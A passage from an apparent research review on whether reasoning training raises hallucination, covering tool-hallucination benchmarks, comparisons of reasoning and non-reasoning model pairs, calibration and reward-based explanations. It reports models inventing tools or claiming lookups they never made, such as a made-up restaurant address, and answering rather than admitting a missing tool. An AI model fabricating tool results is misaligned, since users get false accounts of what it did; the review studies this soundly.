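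The fine-tuned model sometimes did check claims in the prompt. On questions that included a misleading answer in the prompt, accuracy rose from 89.70% to 92.65%. For example, one prompt included the false premise that the Pearl River was China's second-longest river, and the model corrected this to the Yellow River.

Huang and colleagues report only accuracy, so a lower score could mean more false answers or more refusals. They also did not train a version on the same problems with the long reasoning removed. The lower score on ChineseFactEval could therefore come from the reasoning traces, from the machine translation that produced the Chinese half of the data, or from further training a model already trained as an assistant on mathematics alone.

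## Tool-use training with and without a thinking step

A tool is a program, such as a search engine or a payment system, that a model uses by writing a request with the program's name and inputs. Other software runs the request and adds the result to the model's text. When the right tool is missing, a model may write a request anyway or make up a result, like the invented search results in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

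In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) studied tool hallucination by training two copies of the same model with RL on tool-use problems, one with a written thinking step and one without. On requests for which no tool was available, the starting model hallucinated 34.8% of the time, the model trained without thinking 41.4%, and the model trained with thinking 90.2%. The model trained with thinking also learned the training task much better, which makes it harder to say what caused the difference. The experiment used RL rather than SFT, and it measured errors about tools, not recall of facts about the world.

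### SimpleToolHalluBench

Yin and colleagues took 349 tools for areas such as web search, finance and healthcare from an existing agent-safety benchmark. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool. Two people reviewed the requests, with a third to settle disagreements, and removed any that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. This left 296 tools with two requests each.

In the no-tool test, the user names a tool, such as one that looks up restaurant addresses, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one. In one example, the user wants a vehicle rerouted around roadworks, but the only tool updates the vehicle's sensor calibration.

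The correct response in both tests is to admit that the right tool is missing. A judge model, DeepSeek-R1, marks a response as a hallucination if it claims that the missing tool exists, calls a tool, makes one up or simply answers the request. For example, the starting model claimed to have looked up a restaurant and gave its address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The hallucination rate is the share of all responses marked as hallucinations.

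That address is a false claim about the world, whereas a call to the sensor tool is a wrong action that need not assert anything false, so the rate covers more than factual errors. The no-tool requests also presuppose that the tool exists, so the test partly measures how readily a model goes along with a false premise.

### The same training with and without thinking

The training followed ReCall, a method Chen, Sun and colleagues describe in *ReCall stands for Reasoning with Tool Call*. For each training problem, DeepSeek-R1 writes a small artificial environment with its own working tools. The model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues until it gives an answer. GRPO then updates the model using a reward based on the outcome.

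Yin and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these synthetic problems, one with a thinking step and one without. Both versions used the same data, reward function, optimiser and training settings.

| | Hallucination, no tool (%) | Hallucination, distractor (%) | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| RL without thinking | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
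| RL with thinking | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

With 296 requests per test, the 6.6-point rise without thinking is about 20 responses. If each model answered each request once, the margin of error on that rise is about 8 points either way, so the rise could be due to chance. The 49-point gap between the two trained models is far too large to be due to chance. But Yin and colleagues report only one result for each kind of training, so we don't know how much the rates would vary if they repeated the runs.

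The distractor test also favours the model without thinking in two ways. Its prompt for reasoning models instructs them to think first and then call functions, while the prompt for other models omits the thinking step. The judge also probably sees the thinking text, since the labelled examples include it, and its instructions treat mention of the irrelevant tool as a sign of hallucination. A model that writes more about the tool is therefore more likely to be marked as hallucinating.

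The no-tool test avoids the first problem because every model gets the same one-line prompt. The two examples from RL-trained models that Yin and colleagues print for this test contain no thinking. Both begin with "Sure, I'll" and go straight to the missing tool. If these are typical, the 90.2% comes from the effect of training with thinking, not from thinking at the time of the answer. Settling this would require testing both trained models with and without thinking.

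### The difference in reward

Training with a thinking step raised the reward on the training task by 0.23, compared with 0.06 without one. Reward and hallucination rose together during the thinking run, so part of the gap in hallucination between the two models may reflect how much each had learned.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how large that part might be. Without thinking, the no-tool rate rose by 6.6 points for a gain of 0.06 in reward, or 1.1 points for each 0.01. If it kept rising at that pace until the reward reached 0.45, the rate would be

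$$34.8 + 23 \times 1.1 \approx 60\%$$

The thinking model would still be worse, but by 30 points instead of 49. The same calculation for the distractor test gives 89%, which cuts the gap from 36 points to 11.

These estimates are fragile because the relationship may not be a straight line and the 6.6-point rise is uncertain. A true rise of 14 points, at the edge of the margin of error, would put the projected no-tool rate at about 90% and remove the gap. A better check would compare the finished non-thinking model with an earlier version of the thinking model, from when its reward was also 0.28. Yin and colleagues saved a version every 100 steps, but their ablation compares only the finished models.

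Whether to compare the two kinds of training at equal reward depends on the question. A developer choosing between them cares about the total effect, including any harm that comes from learning the task better. For this model and these data, adding the thinking step led to far more hallucination. But every training problem needs the tools that come with it, so a model that learns the task well also learns that calling a tool is always right. Only a comparison at equal reward could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning that lesson more thoroughly.

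Yin and colleagues softened the causal claim in their abstract when they revised the paper. In the first version, from October 2025, they claimed "a causal relationship" between stronger reasoning and tool hallucination, although they had no run without thinking. In the April 2026 revision, they added that run and described reasoning in the abstract as "most closely associated with" the increase. They still wrote in the list of contributions that reasoning-focused RL "inherently" amplifies tool hallucination.

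The word "causal" was defensible for a narrower claim. Yin and colleagues chose the training and measured the model before and after it, so RL with thinking caused the rise in their run. The first version could not show that the thinking, rather than the RL, was responsible. The revision has much better evidence for that, although the difference in reward remains a possible explanation.

### Instruction following and mathematics training

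Huan and colleagues' SFT models lost about 28 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following, so Yin and colleagues checked whether the thinking model had suffered a similar general decline. Its score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8 on IFEval and from 60.8 to 59.4 on ComplexBench, which combines several instructions in one request. On the multi-turn tool-use tasks in the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, its score rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

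Losses of one to three points cannot explain a 55-point rise in hallucination. However, the leaderboard tasks used in the evaluation supply the necessary tools, so they reward the same habit as the training. Testing on the leaderboard's tasks with missing functions would have shown whether the problem also appears outside SimpleToolHalluBench.

Hallucination also rose when the training data contained no tool problems. Yin and colleagues ran GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model hallucinated more in both tests as it got better at mathematics. When asked for the same restaurant's address, it gave "123 S Street, Anytown, USA 12345". They did not train a version on GSM8K without reasoning, so either the reasoning or the RL could have caused this result.

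Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, attributes the GSM8K result to the reward. Every problem has a numerical answer, and a response without one gets no reward, so the model learns to always answer and does so even on questions it should decline. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly argues that if tool training mainly rewards success on problems with tools available, calling a tool can become the default.

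This plausibly explains why hallucination rose at all, but it does not by itself explain the gap between the two tool-trained models, because both had the same reward function and neither was rewarded for declining. The reward could still explain the gap if thinking helped the model learn more from it, so it is important to compare the models at equal reward.

### Distilled models and thinking modes

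Yin and colleagues also tested released models, which provide their only evidence about SFT. DeepSeek made its R1-distilled models by fine-tuning smaller models on DeepSeek-R1's responses, including the reasoning traces. The table gives hallucination rates for all the pairs, with the no-tool rate first and the distractor rate second.

| Model pair | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
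| Qwen2.5-7B: Instruct, R1-distilled | 34.8 / 54.7 | 74.3 / 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: Instruct, R1-distilled | 62.5 / 99.7 | 96.3 / 100 |
| Qwen3-8B: thinking off, on | 4.1 / 36.2 | 5.4 / 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B: thinking off, on | 5.1 / 46.6 | 8.8 / 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B (2507): Instruct, Thinking | 3.4 / 24.0 | 29.4 / 32.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (2507): Instruct, Thinking | 3.7 / 23.3 | 6.1 / 30.7 |
| DeepSeek (671B): V3, R1 | 10.8 / 33.8 | 17.6 / 42.6 |
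| Kimi K2 (1T): Instruct, Thinking | 1.0 / 15.5 | 4.4 / 21.3 |

The two R1-distilled models show large increases in the no-tool test, but they are not matched comparisons. DeepSeek started from a mathematics model for Qwen and the base model for Llama, rather than the Instruct models in the table. The pairs therefore differ in their starting models and assistant training, as well as in the reasoning traces.

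The comparisons for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are better controlled, because thinking mode changes how the model answers without changing its parameters. Most of the differences are small. In the no-tool test, thinking added 4 hallucinated responses out of 296 for Qwen3-8B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. Only the rise from 36.2% to 56.8% in the distractor test is clearly larger than sampling error. All 16 comparisons in the table go in the same direction, which is unlikely by chance but could also result from a shared bias in the prompts or the judging.

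Other tests of Qwen3 found the opposite. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, gave models irrelevant tools whose inputs fit the request. For example, the user asks whether a game is on sale in the PlayStation store, and the only tool checks sales for the Nintendo Switch. Turning thinking on reduced wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, tested Qwen3 both with no tools and with an irrelevant one. Thinking again reduced unnecessary calls, but it also made the model more likely to skip necessary ones.

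The difference may come from what each group counts as an error. Ke and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count errors only in tool calls, while Yin and colleagues also count them in direct answers. Their rate could therefore rise if thinking led a model to call fewer tools and guess more answers. Yin and colleagues report only the total, so this explanation is untested.

The rate of wrong calls also depends heavily on which irrelevant tool the model is given. When Liu and colleagues paired requests and tools at random, the models they tested made wrong calls less than 0.2% of the time, but the rate reached 41.9% when the inputs fitted the tool. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

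*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) compares a thinking and a non-thinking model on 309 computer tasks. The thinking model invented no tool names, while the non-thinking model invented 97, all in two tasks. This is therefore weak evidence that thinking helps in general, but it does show that a model can reason more without inventing more tools.

A rate of 90% is also far from typical of newer and larger models. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the model should complete and one that it should decline. Pairs in which the task to be declined lacked a necessary tool were the easiest of eight kinds. On average, models handled both tasks correctly in 67% of these pairs, ranging from 38.0% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

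### Changes inside the model

To look for a mechanism, Yin and colleagues compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after RL on GSM8K. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models group the same inputs in a similar way. Suppose that $X$ contains one model's hidden states at some layer, with one row for each input and the average row subtracted. The matrix $K = XX^{\top}$ then records how similar the model's representations of each pair of inputs are. If $L$ is the same matrix for the other model, then

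$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is 1 if both models have the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests from SimpleToolHalluBench. Yin and colleagues infer that training on mathematics preserved the representations it used and disturbed those involved in tool use.

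Yin and colleagues' analysis of the tool-trained thinking model fits this account poorly. CKA for that model fell to about 0.86–0.88 in the early layers on both mathematics problems and tool problems like those it was trained on, so the training did not prevent its representations of tool problems from shifting. Huan and colleagues found that the model that shifted furthest from their starting model had the best scores, which is another reason for caution. Yin and colleagues also did not analyse the model trained without thinking, so their results do not link the shift to the thinking step.

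A simple classifier, trained to tell from hidden states whether a response was correct or hallucinated, worked best in the later layers, on the running total to which each layer adds its output. Even there, its accuracy was only about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Ke and colleagues found a much clearer signal in other models. Their detector predicted unnecessary tool calls from the activity of at most 16 neurons, before the model wrote anything. Given one prompt that led to an unnecessary call and one that did not, the detector ranked the first as riskier at least 90% of the time. It picked its neurons from a pool of thousands that Ke and colleagues had selected for their large contributions to the model's computation. Random pools of the same size worked almost as well, so the information is evidently spread widely through the model.

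### Prompting and preference training

Yin and colleagues tried two ways of fixing the thinking model. The first, an instruction not to use tools that the prompt did not provide, made almost no difference. The no-tool rate fell from 90.2% to 87.5%, the distractor rate from 100% to 98.9%, and the reward on the training task from 0.45 to 0.44.

The second method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. When the tool was missing, the preferred response admitted this and the other invented a tool and its output. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the other refused. The second kind of pair was meant to stop the model from declining everything.

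DPO reduced the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, which reversed a little over 60% of the rise in each, but the model still hallucinated more than the starting model. The reward also fell to 0.34, so the model lost nearly half of its gain on the training task.

Yin and colleagues conclude in their revised abstract that reducing hallucination "unavoidably" makes a model less useful, having written "consistently" in the first version. They tried only two methods on one model, which is too little evidence for "unavoidably", and Ke and colleagues reduced hallucination without making models less useful. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make a tool call more or less likely, but only when their detector predicted an error. Across six models, unnecessary calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, and correct calls on requests that needed a tool rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. Those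 models ran without a thinking step and had not been through ReCall training, so the method might work less well on a model that hallucinates as often as the one Yin and colleagues tried to repair.

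## Released reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

So far, the evidence has come mostly from models that researchers trained themselves on a narrow set of problems. Companies train the reasoning models that people use on far more varied data, which they seldom publish. In early 2025, two of these companies reported results that seemed to conflict. DeepSeek found that its reasoning model R1 did better on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, than the model it was built from. OpenAI found that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated more than the older o1.

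### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3

OpenAI (2025) gave results for SimpleQA and for PersonQA, its own set of questions about people, in the system card (safety report) for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. The last column below is 100% minus the other two.

| Test and model | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA: o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA: o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA: o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
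| SimpleQA: o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA: o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA: o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

OpenAI does not say whether its hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones. The two SimpleQA figures for o3 add up to 100%, which suggests that the rate is a share of all questions, and the last column assumes this. If it is a share of attempted questions, o3 still attempted far more PersonQA questions than o1 did, about 88% compared with 56%.

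On PersonQA, o3's hallucination rate was 33%, about double o1's 16%, but its accuracy was also higher. Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false, but added that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's poor results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world.

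The two companies' results therefore conflict much less than they seem to. DeepSeek reported higher accuracy, and o3's accuracy also rose. But o3 gave false answers at a higher rate, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. The comparisons also differ because o1 was already a reasoning model, so OpenAI's figures can't show what happens when a developer adds reasoning training to a model that had none.

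### Hallucination rates in late 2026

These figures are out of date. When the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is harder because the firm removed questions that models had come to answer too easily. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, answers 79% of the v1.1 questions correctly.

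The lowest hallucination rates belong to two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at 4% each. This rate has an unusual denominator, which leaves out the correct answers:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. A model can have a high rate even if it gets few questions wrong overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect), at 67. It fails to answer 21% of questions correctly, so it must get about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore around 57%.

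Gemini 4 Carbon must decline much more often. Its net score is at most 64, the third-best score on the list, which limits its accuracy to roughly 65% given its hallucination rate of 4%. It therefore declined or partially answered at least about a third of the questions. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%, but it is so small that it probably achieves this by declining a great deal.

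Reasoning training does not necessarily give a model a high rate of false answers. That rate depends heavily on how often the model declines to answer, which developers can train separately. Ranking released models does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, so it is more useful to compare each reasoning model with a closely related model without that training.

### Twelve pairs on SimpleQA and TriviaQA

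The broadest comparison of this kind is a 2025 study of 12 pairs, which Yu and colleagues discuss in their survey. The study's researchers gave each reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart the questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and another model graded the answers. They grouped the pairs by how the developer had produced the reasoning model.

In four pairs, the developer had used SFT on reasoning traces followed by RL, and all four reasoning models did better than their counterparts on both tests. In three pairs the developer had used RL alone, and all three reasoning models did worse on TriviaQA. The other five reasoning models came from SFT alone, usually on traces from a stronger model. Their average over the two tests fell in every case:

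| Counterpart and reasoning model | SimpleQA (%) | TriviaQA (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, R1-distilled | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 | 35.2 → 25.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1-distilled | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 | 34.7 → 31.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, R1-distilled | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 | 48.0 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, R1-distilled | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 | 36.9 → 35.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 | 34.2 → 33.8 |

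The researchers conclude that the full sequence of SFT and RL generally reduces hallucination, but that either stage alone tends to increase it. The distilled models' results support this conclusion only modestly. Apart from the Llama-3.1-8B pair, the average fell by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and two of the five models improved on TriviaQA.

A more basic problem is that these accuracy scores don't show how many false answers the models gave. On SimpleQA, accuracy fell from 7.2% for the counterpart to 3.9% for the distilled model. If the counterpart had attempted every question and the distilled model had declined 20% of them (both attempt rates are invented), the share of false answers would have fallen from 92.8% to 76.1%, so hallucination would have fallen along with accuracy. The grading instructions have a separate category for questions not attempted, so the same responses could have shown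 how many answers were false.

The grouping also cannot isolate the effect of the training method. Each company chose its own starting model, prompts, data and rewards, and the reasoning models trained with both SFT and RL may owe their advantage to broader data. This is a serious possibility because Boizard and colleagues found that training on traces helped small models when the data were general and hurt them when the data were only mathematics. The researchers who compared the 12 pairs acknowledge that they used released models because they could not afford to run the training, and they call for more strictly controlled experiments.

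Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, count false answers more directly. They invented more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real ones and discarding any that appeared in a very large collection of text. They then asked models what the terms meant, or when and where the named events took place. Any answer that supplies information must be false, so the hallucination rate is the share of responses that do not abstain. Reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not raise its rate. This would be consistent with the difference coming from training rather than from the length of the reasoning.

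However, rates also varied widely among ordinary assistants of similar size, from 7.3% for Llama 3.1-8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3-12B. Differences in assistant training can therefore easily outweigh any effect of reasoning when the models compared are unmatched. Jung and Gonen also found that models that often abstained on invented concepts tended to abstain on real ones too, so a low rate may partly reflect general caution.

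### Repetition, mismatch and calibration

The researchers who compared the 12 pairs looked for causes in the traces of wrong answers and described two patterns. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also lists both patterns among the characteristic failures of reasoning models.

In flaw repetition, the model keeps restating the same faulty thought in slightly different words. One model, asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, repeated the same invented line until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. That counts as a failure in an accuracy score, but the user receives no false answer, so part of what the study calls hallucination is a failure to finish.

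In think–answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the trace. Asked which musician founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, an R1-distilled model tentatively settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but then answered Fred Hager. The researchers treat Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band. The example still shows a mismatch, but both of the model's names were wrong.

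The table gives the share of wrong answers that showed each pattern, according to a judge model.

| Model (training) | SimpleQA: repetition (%) | SimpleQA: mismatch (%) | TriviaQA: repetition (%) | TriviaQA: mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT then RL) | 5.6 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL alone) | 17.8 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B (SFT alone) | 9.7 | 1.0 | 17.9 | 1.7 |

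Both patterns, getting stuck and giving an answer that contradicts the trace, are more common in DeepMath-Zero than in GLM-4-Z1-32B, as the researchers' account would predict. But the models also differ in size, and smaller models may get stuck more easily whatever their training. Even for DeepMath-Zero on SimpleQA, at most 22.4% of wrong answers show either pattern. In the rest, the model reached an answer without getting stuck and gave one that matched its trace. The researchers found neither pattern in the non-reasoning counterparts, but the second couldn't occur there because those models write no trace.

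They also measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. It sorts the answers into groups $b$ of similar confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers $n_b$ out of the total $n$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

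An ECE of 0.15 means that confidence and accuracy are 15 percentage points apart on average.

| Reasoning model | Training | ECE of counterpart | ECE of reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT then RL | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | SFT alone | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-14B | SFT alone | 0.110 | 0.183 |

Calibration changed in the same direction as accuracy overall, and the researchers infer that poor calibration accompanies the extra hallucination. The sizes of the changes match less well. Calibration worsened most in Qwen3-14B, which became slightly more accurate on TriviaQA, and barely changed in the R1-distilled Qwen-14B, which lost almost six points of accuracy. Sampling settings add some uncertainty because the researchers used a lower temperature for the distilled models than for their Qwen2.5 counterparts. A lower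 temperature makes repeated answers agree more often, which raises measured confidence even if the model's knowledge is the same.

One further result is unusable as printed. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's hidden states whether it would answer a question correctly. They reported that the probe worked worse on models trained by SFT alone or RL alone, and concluded that these models had lost an internal signal of their own uncertainty. But in the first version of the paper, nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the same models' TriviaQA accuracies, which looks like a copying error. For the Llama-3.1-8B pair, both tables give 63.2 and 47.2. Another printed value, 15.5%, is implausible for a working yes-or-no classifier, because reversing its predictions would make them 84.5% accurate.

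The researchers ruled out the explanation that models hallucinate more when training changes their parameters more. The difference between GLM-4-Z1-32B's parameters and its counterpart's was almost 300 times as large as the difference between DeepMath-Zero's and its counterpart's, yet only GLM-4-Z1-32B improved.

### Li and Ng's comparison on three hallucination benchmarks

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) draws the broader conclusion that RL for reasoning significantly increases hallucination. Li and Ng published the work at NeurIPS as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*. They compared six reasoning models with six others on TruthfulQA, HalluQA (a Chinese benchmark of 450 questions) and the question-answering part of HaluEval. In their version of HaluEval, the model has to pick the correct answer from two candidates.

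The table gives the percentage of truthful answers (or of correct choices, for HaluEval) for three of the six pairs. It also includes a row for GPT-4o and o1, which are not one of the six pairs, but their figures come from the same results.

| Models compared | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
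| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R1-distilled Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| GPT-4o, o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |

Only two of the six pairs include a model trained with large-scale RL, DeepSeek-R1 in one and Alibaba's QwQ-32B in the other. The other four reasoning models are R1-distilled, so they were trained by SFT. Li and Ng include them because their reasoning style is similar, but their scores can't show what RL does. OpenAI did train o1 with RL, and o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three benchmarks.

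The largest drops are the least believable. A score of 11.6% on HaluEval's two-way choice is far below guessing and, by the same calculation as for Huan and colleagues' HaluEval scores, suggests that the scorer could parse at most about 23% of the answers. The 6.9% on TruthfulQA is also suspect because evasive answers count as truthful there, so the other 93% would all have to assert something false. Ren and colleagues found that more than 90% of answers from small Qwen3 models were truthful after training on traces. Unfinished or badly formatted responses probably explain much of the difference.

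The evidence that some of the errors are real is better for DeepSeek-R1. Li and Ng read 200 of R1's responses to HaluEval questions that R1 got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got right. In most, the reasoning contained the error. In others, R1 reasoned correctly and then gave a different answer, or reached the right answer but kept reasoning until it arrived at a wrong one. They chose only questions on which R1 did worse, so the sample can't show how often reasoning corrected a mistake V3 made.

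R1 improved on SimpleQA but got worse on these three benchmarks. It may have scored lower on them without losing factual knowledge, because they also reward other abilities, such as resisting a common misconception. Yu and colleagues also cite long-answer tests in which R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more than other models, but the answers differed in how much detail they gave.

Later surveys omit some of the detail in these mixed results. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) groups the 12-pair comparison with Li and Ng's and describes both as consistently finding more hallucination in reasoning models, leaving out the four pairs that improved. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* is more careful. It describes the evidence for more hallucination as growing, but the effect of complete training pipelines as still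 under debate.

### Three explanations based on the reward

Li and Ng offer a three-part theory of why RL would cause hallucination when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

The first concerns noise in training. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers correctly, and let $s$ be the direction in which a correct answer would push the parameters. In the simplest form of RL, each response contributes an update of $s$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. The average update is $ps$, and the variance is

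$$\text{Var} = p(1-p)\,\lVert s\rVert^2$$

When $p$, the model's chance of answering correctly, is small, the variance of the updates is also small, but their standard deviation is large relative to the size of the average update. The ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right once in 100 attempts. Li and Ng argue that such erratic updates make training unstable.

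Li and Ng's second explanation is randomness. The model must keep trying varied responses to find correct answers that it rarely produces. They express this requirement as a lower limit on entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible outputs. A model that spreads them widely is more likely to write something false.

The third is that training can get stuck. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, every response gets a reward of 0, and nothing pushes the model towards a better answer. Real models are almost never completely certain, but they can be close enough for this to happen. With $p$ at 0.01 and eight responses to a question, there is a 92% chance that none is correct. In GRPO, all eight then have an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from the question.

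The mathematics describes real difficulties in learning from a sparse reward, but the argument that these difficulties cause hallucination is weak. Noisy updates could slow learning without making false statements more common. A model that is stuck on a wrong answer keeps an old error, which doesn't explain why a reasoning model would make more errors than the model it started from. The second explanation also assumes a lower limit on entropy without showing that actual training runs keep entropy high, and it attributes hallucination to too much variety, while the third attributes it to too little. The theory also doesn't account for the largest drops in the results, since those models learned by SFT. Copying R1's errors alone can't explain these drops either, because R1 scored far higher.

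Ravikumar's simpler explanation, that such a reward never gives a model credit for declining to answer, would also fit o3's results on PersonQA. Yu and colleagues find support for this idea across several studies, but they point out that no one has yet run the decisive experiment, which would train copies of one model on the same data with different rewards and repeat each run several times.

### A reward for each factual sentence

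Li and Ng also propose a remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which checks the reasoning as well as the answer. It splits a trace into sentences, and a verifier model compares each one with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait" or "Let me think". The reward for a response with $N$ sentences is

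$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the $j$-th sentence. A correct answer reached through two supported sentences, one neutral and one contradicted, earns $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} = 1.25$.

FSPO then adjusts the GRPO advantage sentence by sentence. If a response has a positive advantage but contains a false sentence, FSPO reverses the sign for that sentence's tokens, so training makes them less likely. It also reverses the sign for supported sentences in a response with a negative advantage, so training makes their tokens more likely. Ordinary GRPO would reward every sentence in a successful response, including the false ones.

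Li and Ng used RL to train three models on 2,000 questions that require combining several facts, along with about 8,000 mathematics problems. The mathematics problems had only the usual reward for the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Base rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The other two models also improved on all three. A single RL run can therefore improve a model's mathematics and its scores on TruthfulQA and HaluEval.

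The HaluEval gain probably overstates the effect on factual reliability. Many of the training questions come from HotpotQA, the dataset that Li, Cheng and colleagues used to build HaluEval's question-answering items. Training also teaches a model to give its answer in the format required for scoring, which could greatly affect the score of a model that started at chance. FSPO outperformed ordinary GRPO on the same data mixture, so its sentence-level checks seem to help. But if Li and Ng's main claim were right, ordinary GRPO should have left the model worse than it started, and they do not report that it did.

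### A criterion for a trade-off between reasoning and reliability

In their survey, Yu and colleagues set out what it would take to show that better reasoning comes at the expense of factual reliability. They call it a matched joint adverse effect. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in reasoning ability that an intervention causes and $\Delta F$ the change in factual reliability, both on scales where higher is better. Then

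$$D = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Delta R > \delta_R \text{ and } \Delta F < -\delta_F \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The margins $\delta_R$ and $\delta_F$ are the smallest changes that would matter, and the researcher has to choose them before seeing the results. The evidence must also rule out chance as an explanation for both changes together. The comparison must be matched, so that only the factor under study differs.

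The R1-distilled Llama-8B had the largest fall among the distilled models in the 12-pair comparison, which makes it a good candidate. Its average accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA was 9.6 points below its counterpart's. In Li and Ng's results, it scored 89.1% on MATH-500, compared with 33.1% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With both margins set at 2 points,

$$\Delta R = 89.1 - 33.1 = +56.0 > 2, \qquad \Delta F = 25.6 - 35.2 = -9.6 < -2$$

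so $D = 1$. The pair still fails the criterion, because the comparison is not matched. The two differences come from separate studies with different prompts and graders. DeepSeek started from the base version of Llama rather than the Instruct version in the mathematics comparison. Even a clean before-and-after test of the base model would show only the combined effect of DeepSeek's 800,000 training examples. To isolate the reasoning traces, someone would have to train the same base model on the same questions with the traces removed. The factual score would also need to count false answers separately from abstentions.

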